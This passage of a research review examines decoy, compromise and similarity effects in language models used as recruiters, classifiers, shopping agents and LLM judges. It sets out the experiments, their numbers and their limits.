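Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce or strengthen biases. Their evidence is weaker for decoys than for the other two biases they studied, a preference for guaranteed outcomes and a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions. Five of the six decoy scores rose after tuning in the comparisons of DaVinci with DaVinci-003, T5 with Flan-T5 and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, but only three of the tuned scores were above zero. Part of the rise therefore came from the disappearance of negative scores, which in DaVinci's case meant that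 the tuned model no longer habitually picked the last option.

They also tested an early version of GPT-4. It sometimes declined to choose, so they first showed it an unrelated example, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. It scored 0.38 for expensive targets and 0.05 for cheaper ones, and only the larger score was statistically significant. DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 and 0.03 in the same format. GPT-4's 38-point gain is far above the average of about nine points that Huber and colleagues found in students, but it applies only to expensive targets, in a model that is now several generations old.

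Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, later asked where such biases come from. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, repeating every combination with three random seeds. The tuned models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared a set of instructions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers followed the same pattern.

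None of the 32 biases in this study was a decoy effect, so it is unclear whether its conclusion about pretraining extends to decoys. Its results on random seeds are still a reason for caution about the table above, where each row describes a single trained model. Three copies of OLMo, tuned on the same instructions and differing only in random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

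Position can still bias the results of newer experiments. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly favour options near the start of a list as the list gets longer. This held when the numbering of the answers was reversed, so it doesn't come from a preference for low numbers. Averaging over all orders treats the target and competitor equally, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If a model relies more on position when there are more options, it relies less on what the options are, and that alone will move the odds between the target and competitor towards even.

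### Job candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran a more complete test of the attraction effect in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and fill one of six jobs: full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist, house cleaner or nurse. Each job required two qualifications, which they told the models were equally important.

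In one prompt, a candidate for a nursing job had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while a rival had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so only the first candidate beat it on both. The two main candidates each had nine years in total, so a recruiter who followed the instructions had no reason to prefer either.

The researchers used all six orders of the candidates, because both models strongly favoured certain positions or letters. For GPT-3.5, they read the probability of each answer directly. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so they collected 100 answers for each order. They again measured the target's share with the decoy minus its share without it.

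The decoy raised the target's share in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, though the average effect was larger with GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer. In that job, the target's share rose significantly when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target. They found this decoy by trying every combination of qualifications, so the result is weaker evidence than the results with a decoy fixed in advance.

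Trying every combination also produced a map of where an added candidate helps or hurts the target. Candidates who were better than the target or the competitor had no work permit, so they served as phantom decoys that the recruiter could not hire.

| Added candidate | Usual effect on the target's share |
|---|---|
| Worse than the target on both qualifications, but not worse than the competitor on both | Rises |
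| Worse than the competitor on both, but not worse than the target on both | Falls |
| Worse than both of them on both | Changes little |
| Better than the target, but has no work permit | Often rises, less consistently |
| Extreme, so that the target is the most balanced | Rises, mainly with GPT-4 |
| More balanced than either, and not dominated | Falls markedly |

The first three rows are good evidence of attraction. A general liking for one candidate can't explain why a decoy helps whichever candidate dominates it, and a dislike of longer lists can't explain why a decoy that both candidates dominate makes little difference. The phantom row agrees with most of Pettibone and Wedell's results with people, and it is a problem for Howes and colleagues' account for the same reason.

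The evidence for a compromise effect comes from decoys such as a candidate with one year of one qualification and eight of the other. With GPT-4, these decoys raised the target's share of all choices, which is stronger than the usual compromise effect because it violates regularity. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because, under Luce's rule, a third candidate as strong as the other two would lower the target's share from 50% to 33% with no compromise effect.

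When Valkanova and Yordanov replaced "their" with "his" or "her" in the descriptions they gave GPT-3.5, the decoy generally helped the target only if both had the same gender. They suggest that people and models compare similar candidates more easily. That fits Rath and Marupudi's account of attraction in people, although a different pronoun doesn't make it harder to see that six years is more than five. With GPT-4, gender made no consistent difference across the six jobs.

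The researchers then added a warning to the prompt that explained decoy effects, gave an example of a biased choice and recommended ways to avoid such choices. On average, the warning didn't significantly reduce the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced and even reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but slightly increased it for other jobs. A comparison of six jobs can detect only a large and fairly uniform benefit, so a smaller one remains possible. Changing the description of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

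Decoys can occur unintentionally in real hiring. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an old CV left in a database may act as a decoy for the same person's current one. An applicant could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name. However, real CVs contain far more than two qualifications, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect still occurs with them.

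Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, report attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects in several GPT models. The models' maps of decoy positions differed somewhat from those for people. When asked for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use chatbots, the models still gave answers that depended on the set of options. The one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, so the results are hard to compare with those of the hiring study.

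Training data may also include published decoy experiments, so models may have learned to reproduce their results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of language models that imitate particular people, guards against this by testing attraction and compromise with newly invented products. Memorization alone does not easily explain the hiring results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded in an orderly way to decoys across the whole map. But a model could still have learned the general rule that a dominated option is included to favour another.

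### Options that take almost no probability

Removing an option tests the same property as adding one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is in the respondent's life. When the answers include "not at all important", a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". When that answer is removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the model had given it very little.

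The odds between the two remaining answers are 12 to 1 with the extra answer and 5 to 1 without it, so IIA fails. Regularity fails too, because including the extra answer raises "very important" from 75% to 84%. The share of "not very important" fell by half, whereas a compromise effect would have raised it, because the extra answer means it is no longer at the end of the scale. One possible reason is that the model treats the last answer on the list as the opposite of the first, whatever its exact wording.

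Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju studied this kind of change on a much larger scale in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026). They tested Jev, an online model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option rather than a written answer. They gave it messages from bank customers, requests to a digital assistant and news stories, and asked which category each belonged to. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model.

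For each text, they started with a menu of the correct category and the wrong category that Jev found most plausible. They then added a third category and measured how the odds between the first two changed. They concentrated on texts where both categories had at least a 5% chance, because the odds are hard to measure when either probability is near zero.

The changes are in nats, the unit for the natural logarithm of the odds. Doubling the odds raises their logarithm by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A shift of 0.20 nats multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.22, and a shift of 0.52 nats by about 1.68. In the table, the typical size ignores the direction of each shift and allows for Jev's slightly different answers to identical calls. The direction columns show the average shift, where positive numbers mean a shift towards the correct category.

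| Added category | Typical size, in nats | Average direction when listed last | Average direction when listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

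Every kind of added category changed the odds by more than random variation could explain. Even categories from an unrelated subject did so, though they received at most 0.1% of the probability. These shifts didn't often change Jev's top choice. Across all the bank messages, adding a category that was not a paraphrase changed it in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated a call. But a shift of 0.3 nats can turn a probability of 70% into 63% or 76%, which matters to a company that acts automatically above a threshold such as 65%.

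Adding a category similar to the wrong one produced a similarity effect when the added category came last. It raised the log-odds of the correct category by 0.099 nats, which increases the odds by about 10%. Adding a category similar to the correct one should have lowered those odds, but the average shift was almost zero when the added category came last and slightly favoured the correct one when it came first.

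Part of the reason may be that adding almost anything at the end of the list slightly helped the correct category. Compared with adding a random category, which gave +0.03 nats, adding one similar to the wrong answer gave about 0.07 nats more, and adding one similar to the correct answer gave about 0.03 nats less. A similarity effect predicts both directions, but the second difference is too small to be sure of.

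The paraphrase gives a more exact test because Luce's rule and elimination by aspects predict different results for near-copies. The predictions in the table assume that the paraphrase is as strong as the original.

| | Correct category | Wrong category | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
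| Jev's average | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev's result falls between the two. The correct category kept nearly all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase took only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wording. The odds of the correct category against the wrong one rose by 0.365 nats, or 53% of the rise that elimination by aspects predicts. These figures are averages over cases that varied a good deal, and the paraphrase scored higher than the original in a quarter of them.

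Longer lists produced larger shifts. With unrelated categories as padding, the typical shift grew from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. With 255 options, the padding received 6.8% of the probability, and Jev's accuracy on all texts had fallen from 85.3% to 81.4%. Padding with related categories did less damage. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the probability of the correct category by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shifts therefore depend on the list of options for that question, not just on how much text the caller sends.

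Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two other systems. One, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities. The other puts all the options into a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained language model, and reads off the probability of each category's name. The accuracy figures below cover only texts where Jev found two categories plausible, so they are lower than its overall accuracy.

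| System | Typical shift from one added option, in nats | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255, mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B behaves almost as Luce's rule predicts, as expected of a system that scores options separately. This can be a disadvantage because a paraphrase of the wrong category takes probability from the correct one. Kev-4B's accuracy fell the most as the list grew because every wrong category received its own share of probability. Qwen's large shifts fit the idea that reading the options together lets them affect one another. But its accuracy with two options was only slightly better than chance, so the shifts may partly reflect its poor ability to identify the right answer.

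The researchers also tried to remove the problem by asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each category. The ratio between any two "yes" probabilities hardly changed, whatever else they asked about. But picking the category with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list, and with 128 categories the gap was almost 16 points. Seeing the alternatives seems to help Jev distinguish between similar categories, so a user who wants scores that don't depend on the list has to accept more mistakes.

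Rajput and colleagues predicted that an attraction effect would make the wrong answer's share rise when a category similar to it was added. The share fell instead, so they rejected attraction. Their conclusion applies only to the kind of option they added. They chose similar categories by comparing numerical representations of the names, and similar meaning doesn't make one category worse than another on known attributes.

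A classification task may not allow an asymmetrically dominated decoy that favours the wrong category. If all that matters is how well a category fits the text, any decoy that fits worse than the wrong category also fits worse than the correct one, so both categories dominate it. The researchers would need a second attribute on which the wrong category beats the correct one. They list tests of dominance, compromise and regularity as future work.

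### Does reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could weaken an attraction effect, because a model could identify the decoy as worse than the target and then compare only the other two options. Several decoy tests don't allow written reasoning. The tests in Valkanova and Yordanov's study and in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) both require a single-letter answer.

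Studies of related behaviour differ on how much reasoning helps. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed basic rules of rational choice more often when they reasoned first. For example, Qwen3 with reasoning almost always took a gamble when its average winnings were higher than a guaranteed payment, and refused it when they were lower. If a model calculates the value of each gamble in this way, adding a decoy should not change its choice.

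One of the rules in that study, called independence, is about lotteries and is different from IIA. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, they should still prefer A when there is the same chance that a third lottery will replace whichever one they chose. The choice is always between two options, so a model could pass this test and still react to a decoy.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no such benefit from reasoning when it tested models on 30 short stories about decisions. It compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four model families, and varied how much reasoning was allowed. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce any model's bias. The study tested six biases, including anchoring and framing, but did not test decoy effects.

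The two results can both be right. A model can solve a choice between gambles by reasoning its way through a formula, but many everyday decisions have no formula. Most decoy experiments are more like the everyday decisions, because experimenters choose a target and competitor that are about equally good. For the nurses with nine years' experience each, careful reasoning leads to a tie that the model still has to break. Reasoning might therefore remove decoy effects where one option is clearly better and leave them in place where the options are close.

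Written reasoning can also make position matter more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of position bias for four small models with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1. For Qwen 3, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the bias grew and changed direction. Experimenters who add an option to a reasoning model's menu therefore need to vary the order as carefully as they would with older models.

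Some of the largest recent studies of bias in language models did not test decoys. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models, but none of the eight biases they tested involved adding an option. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) includes 140,000 product choices and examines the influence of context, meaning a sentence placed before a choice between two products. The researchers created five versions of each product at rising prices and paired versions next to each other in price. Showing three adjacent versions together would have tested the compromise effect.

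### Shopping agents

A shopping agent is a program that uses a language model to browse products and buy one for a user. Sellers and platforms would have a reason to plant decoys if agents responded to them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market with six sellers, a platform that ranks their products and an agent that chooses among them. The platform can also place a decoy to help a particular product.

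The simulated agent was a formula, not a language model. It scored each product on quality and price, added a bonus if the product had a good position, a badge, a manipulative description or a decoy, and then applied Luce's rule. Affonso therefore assumed that decoys work, citing shifts of 20% to 30% in people's choices. Even so, decoys alone left consumers about as well off as before, while a bias towards certain positions alone reduced the benefit to consumers by 29%. The simulation suggests that a decoy may have a minor effect compared with a high place in the ranking, but it can't show how a real agent would respond to a decoy.

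In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models in a copy of an online shop. In the main experiments, each agent had two product pages open and wrote down its reasoning before each action. The researchers varied prices, ratings, the order of the pages and short messages such as "This product is a best seller!". Some of these changes shifted an agent's choices by more than 90 percentage points, while none shifted the choices of 30 human participants by more than about ten.

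Such strong reactions would make a decoy experiment harder to design. If an agent nearly always buys the better-rated product, a decoy can hardly increase how often it does so. Flan-T5's tendency to choose expensive products caused the same problem. The experimenter would first have to find pairs in which one product has the better rating, the other has the lower price, and the agent buys each about half the time. Adding a third page with a product that is worse than only one of them could then show whether the agent's preference shifts.

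## Do the effects appear when people or LLM judges rank full texts?

A third text can change how people rank two others, and probably how LLM judges rank them too. There is much less evidence that these changes come from the kind of dominance that produces an attraction effect. The best experiment on people used documents from search-engine tests rather than model responses. The closest test of LLM judges used full model responses, but the researchers didn't design the third response as a decoy.

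### People ranking documents

Search engine developers hire people to judge how relevant documents are to a topic, much as AI developers hire annotators to judge responses. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked crowd workers to rank three documents on one topic by relevance. The documents were web pages, news stories or medical articles, with 50 sets of each kind.

| Document | How Eickhoff chose it |
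|---|---|
| A | Relevant to the topic |
| B | Not relevant |
| C, the decoy | Similar to B, but a weaker match to the topic |
| D, the control | Not relevant, and unlike both A and B |

In one condition workers saw A, B and C, and in the other they saw A, B and D, both in random order. Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when it was shown with C, but only 12% of the time when it was shown with D. A was the most common first choice in both conditions.

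These figures are enough to show that IIA fails. With D in the set, A and D took the other 88% of first places, and A took more of them than D, so A had at least 44%. The odds of A over B were therefore at least 3.7 to 1. With C in the set instead, A had at most 65% of first places, so the odds were at most 1.9 to 1.

Nobody ranked A and B alone, so the experiment can't show directly whether adding C raised B's share. But fixed preferences are unlikely to explain the results. If every worker had a fixed ranking, at least 35% would prefer B to A, because that many put B first when C was included. Only 12% put B first when D was included, so at least 23% would have to rank D first, B second and A last, even though A is the only relevant document. If all the workers had ranked at random, only one in six would have given that order. Eickhoff reports neither the number of workers nor a margin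 of error for this comparison.

Asymmetric dominance may not explain any effect the third document, C, had on how workers compared A and B. The workers judged only relevance, and both A and B beat C on it. The mouldy orange in Frederick and colleagues' experiments had the same problem. Eickhoff also measured C's inferiority with BM25, a keyword-matching formula, so workers may not have seen C as worse than B.

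At least two other explanations are possible. Workers might have inferred what the topic was about from the subject that the two similar documents shared, which would make B seem more relevant. Or the similar documents might have confused them. B's 35% is close to the one-third it would get if everyone guessed.

Eickhoff also trained search programs on the workers' judgments. Programs trained on labels from the decoy menus did worse in all six comparisons than programs trained on judgments of one document at a time, and the difference was statistically significant in four. This suggests that a bias in rankings can carry over into a system that learns from them, and the same might happen with a reward model. But for the decoy menus, Eickhoff counted only the top-ranked document as relevant, so some of the drop in performance may come from that rule rather than from the decoy.

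### Decoys in search logs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for naturally occurring decoys in the logs of three laboratory studies of web search. They counted one search result as a decoy for another if the two had similar content, appeared within five places of each other, and differed by at least two grades of relevance. They found 792 documents with a decoy, called targets, and compared them with similar control documents that had no decoy nearby.

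The adjusted figures below account for each document's position in the results, the search task and the user. The usefulness scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Study | Clicks on controls | Clicks on targets | Adjusted change in the odds of a click | Adjusted change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 13.9% | 13.9% | +44% | +0.14 |
| THU-KDD | 20.7% | 22.7% | +24% | +0.16 |
| THUIR2018 | 17.5% | 30.6% | +141% | +0.36 |

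All six adjusted changes are statistically significant. People also spent longer on targets, but the difference was significant only in the third study.

A pilot study of the first two datasets, *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (Chen, Sakai and colleagues, 2023), wrongly describes the first result as a 36.3% increase in the likelihood of a click. The 0.363 is a change in the log odds, so it multiplies the odds by $e^{0.363}$, or 1.44. This would raise a document's click rate from 13.9% to about 18.8%.

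We can't tell from the logs whether decoys caused these differences, because the targets and the controls are different documents. The most likely alternative explanation is that the targets were more relevant. A target had to be at least two grades more relevant than its decoy, so it could never come from the bottom two grades. A control only had to be within two grades of the target it resembled, so it could be as poor as a decoy. Chen and colleagues did not adjust for relevance, and people would probably click more on relevant results with or without a decoy.

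The usefulness scores don't provide separate evidence, because the researchers gave every unclicked document a score of zero. More clicks therefore raise the average even if people find the documents no more useful. The analysis also has no competitor. A person can click on several results, so a click on the target doesn't mean another document lost one.

In the third dataset, users who knew less about a topic gave higher usefulness scores to documents with decoys. Howes and colleagues' theory would predict this, because a less certain judge has more reason to treat a decoy as evidence. But people who know little about a topic may find most documents on it more useful, with or without decoys.

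An experiment can control for differences between documents by showing the same ones with and without a decoy. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, did this with web pages about COVID-19 treatments, asking people and language models how credible the pages were. Both showed decoy effects, but the models showed them across more topics and conditions. Larger and newer models were generally better at telling credible pages from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate misinformation higher when a more conspicuous piece of misinformation appeared with it.

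This is better evidence of causation than the logs, but it is about ratings rather than rankings. A false page may look more credible beside a worse one and still rank below a true page. If a decoy raises the ratings of both other pages, their order may not change.

### The same two responses beside a different third

The most useful experiment would show judges the same two model responses with and without a third. A limited literature search found no such experiment with human annotators, and none in which researchers planted a dominated decoy among full responses for an LLM judge, though such experiments may exist. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human annotators.

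The question matters in practice because some developers already collect long rankings from LLM judges. For example, *Are You Sure?* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a model to rank seven responses at once, after a short note on the strengths and weaknesses of each.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran the closest test. They took sets of four responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and asked two Llama 3 models to judge the menus {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. They counted how often the models reversed their order of preference between A and B. A and B kept the same positions in both menus, so a change of position can't explain a reversal.

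| Judge | A and B shown first, then C or D | C or D shown first, then A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% reversed | 17.0% reversed |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% reversed | 13.5% reversed |

The rates were slightly lower, between 6.0% and 14.6%, when the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions. So the order of A and B sometimes changed, but it stayed the same in at least 83% of cases.

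Some of these reversals could be noise. If a judge puts A above B with probability $p$ in both menus, and the two judgments are independent, they will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A judge that favours A 94% of the time in each menu would therefore reverse the order in about 11% of cases without reacting to C or D. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the order reverses when the same menu is repeated, so it is unclear how much of the 7% to 17% is noise.

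The difference between the two columns is more informative. Both models reversed the order of A and B more often when the response that changed came first. Llama 3 processes text from beginning to end, so a response at the start can affect how it processes A and B, while one at the end can affect only the final judgment. The result fits the idea that the changed response influences the comparison. But putting that response first also moves A and B to second and third, and a model might be less certain about responses later in the list.

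Even if the third response caused every reversal, the result would not show an attraction, compromise or similarity effect. C and D are ordinary responses with no planned relation to A or B, and the test counts reversals regardless of which response gained. Both menus have three responses, so comparing them can't show whether adding a response raises another's share. Tests on shorter options share some of these limits. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) found that removing one answer to a multiple-choice question changed how models ranked the others. Removing the correct answer had the largest effect.

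Adding a response to a list can also change the positions of the others, which can affect how they are ranked. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which LLM judges ranked a list of texts by how funny or persuasive they were. When ranking for humour, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters ranked the first text in the list last in 67% of cases, and a Llama model with 70 billion did so in 39%. If an experimenter adds a decoy at the top of such a list, the text that used to be first may rise in the ranking simply because it is no longer first in the list.

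Other rankings show hardly any position bias. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five responses by LLM judges. Each position produced the winner between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position didn't matter. The bias also depended on the task in the humour study, where Qwen's figure fell to 4% in one of the other settings. Experimenters therefore have to measure position bias for each judge and prompt they use.

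### Ranking eight candidate answers

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that might look like evidence of menu dependence. It used 15,336 questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote many answers to each question and then ranked them in 67,163 pools of eight. When ranking, it saw the reasoning behind each answer but not the final choice.

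Ji and colleagues found that the judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one from the same pool more often when a larger share of all the answers to that question was correct. On questions with the fewest correct answers, the judge did worse than chance. According to a curve fitted to the results, its reliability was halfway between chance and its highest level when 14.7% of the answers were correct.

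Ji and colleagues tested whether correct answers help the judge recognise other correct ones, or whether many wrong ones mislead it, by showing it pools with exactly two correct and six wrong answers for 12,184 questions. Reliability still rose with the share of correct answers that the model had originally produced, and the halfway point was 12.2%. The mix of answers shown therefore can't be the main reason that reliability varies. Questions that a model rarely answers correctly also tend to produce wrong answers whose reasoning is hard to tell from correct reasoning.

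The source of the answers also matters. When another model, Mimo v2.5, wrote the answers with its reasoning mode on, the judge's reliability rose steeply with the share of correct answers, but it hardly varied with that share when the reasoning mode was off. The same judge averaged 84.9% reliability in both cases.

These results don't establish a decoy effect, because they compare different answers to different questions. A judge that follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly could produce them too. If a hard question yields wrong answers with high strengths, the judge will often rank them above the correct ones, but the order of any two answers still won't depend on the other six. To detect menu dependence, researchers would have to compare the same correct answer with the same wrong one in pools where the other six differ.

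Ji and colleagues' stored rankings may already contain such cases. They drew five pools for each question from the same collection of answers. If a question has 16 answers, a given pair has about a one-in-three chance of appearing together in at least two pools.

They also varied the pool size. Choosing the judge's top answer instead of the most common answer raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in pools of two, but made no reliable difference in pools of 16. Majority voting improves as the number of answers grows, which leaves less room for the judge to improve on it, so this result doesn't show that longer lists mislead the judge.

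### Cycles and conflicting scores

LLM judges are also inconsistent in ways that don't come from adding a third response. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons contradicted one another in 15.2% of groups of responses, and its scores conflicted with its direct comparisons in 23.3% of pairs.

Suppose a judge sees two responses at a time and picks T over C, C over D, and D over T. These choices form a preference cycle, so any ranking of all three responses must reverse at least one choice. The cycle doesn't predict which response will gain, and it doesn't depend on one response dominating another. Pairwise comparisons also can't show whether adding D changes the choice between T and C, so a judge without cycles may still rank two responses differently depending on which other responses are shown.

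Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose three annotators have the fixed rankings T, C, D; C, D, T; and D, T, C. Two of the three prefer T to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to T. The majority preferences form a cycle, but each annotator orders T and C the same way with or without D.

Most of the failures that Wang and colleagues found involved ties. For example, a judge may call T and C equal, and C and D equal, but prefer T to D. This can happen if the judge overlooks small differences that become noticeable when they add up.

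A score-comparison conflict occurs, for example, when a judge gives T four points out of five and C three in separate prompts, then picks C when it sees both. There is again no third response, and the judge is performing two different tasks. Some conflicts also result from rounding. Wang and colleagues count a conflict when two responses get the same score but the judge picks a winner, and ties are bound to be common on a five-point scale. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9%.

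Tripathi and colleagues found a related difference between scoring and comparing. They gave LLM judges pairs of responses that followed the user's formatting instructions equally well but differed in features such as assertiveness. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the losing response in each pair to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

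So minor differences count for more when a judge reads two responses together. A third response might change which of these differences the judge notices, but this experiment only changed one of the two responses and did not add a third.

### Preferences formed on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled preference between responses and instead form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They draw on decades of psychology research, including experiments in which people chose one option but rated the other higher. If they are right, the other responses on the screen could affect what stands out. For example, a rambling third answer might make annotators think about length when they would otherwise have compared the first two on accuracy.

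Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, where the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54.

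Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference, like the greeting, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, like the answer about Kanye. These proportions apply only to cases they had selected for inconsistency. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

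Inattention could explain some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. A harder problem for multi-response ranking is that neither test deliberately changed the set of responses shown. If other responses were on the screen when people gave the PRISM ratings, changes in those responses might explain some of the differences, but the test doesn't separate their effect from that of changes in mood or attention.

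Annotators with no preference would rank more or less at random, which would move the odds between T and C towards even whatever the third response was. If annotators instead form a preference on the spot from what stands out, the effect should depend on which response is added, so only this second case could produce an attraction or compromise effect.

An experiment on LLM judges only weakly supports the idea that they form preferences in a similar way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 for choice blindness, the failure to notice when somebody misreports your choice. After the model picked one of two responses, the experimenter told it that it had preferred the other and asked why that one was stronger. The model noticed the error in 99 of 100 cases, which is unsurprising because its original answer was still in the conversation. In the remaining case, where its preference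 had been weak, it accepted the false claim and praised the response it had just called unhelpful and repetitive.

A study by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, comes closer to testing whether the set of available answers affects how judges rank them. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest models of 2025, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. On the hard questions, people also gave incompatible judgments for 33% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

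Feng and colleagues also counted how many judgments would have to change to make each judge's choices fit a single ranking. For people judging the hard questions, the average was 6.5 of the 30 judgments per question. But about five of these changes follow from the order swaps alone, because 33% of the 15 pairs is five, and each needs at least one correction. That leaves only one or two changes per question that could come from applying different standards to different pairs.

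For LLM judges, Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistencies to "situational preference", meaning that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. In support, they found that asking a judge to write its own criteria first reduced inconsistency between the two orders of a pair by 16.1% and departures from a single ranking by 11.0%. If the criteria do change from one pair to the next, adding a third response could also change them. The experiment didn't test this because judges only compared two answers at a time.

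## What happens when some of the responses are near-duplicates?

The similarity effect is the easiest of the three to produce by accident. Its decoy only has to resemble one of the existing responses and be about as good, whereas the attraction and compromise effects need a decoy in a particular position relative to both. Developers who collect responses by asking one language model the same question several times will often get a similarity decoy.

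Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers. Many of the differences between the responses are superficial, such as wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer in the set to be ranked therefore depends on the sampling as well as on what people like.

### How often models repeat themselves

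*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured similarity with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Mixing models reduced similarity only a little, since the average between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

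These figures overstate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

Near-duplicates are easier to see when responses are counted by idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85% did. If a developer drew four of those 617 at random, there would be a 52% chance that all four compared time to a river and a 37% chance that exactly three did. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other prompts would usually produce less repetition.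 Two river metaphors may also differ enough in phrasing for a judge to prefer one.

### Two equivalent answers and a rival

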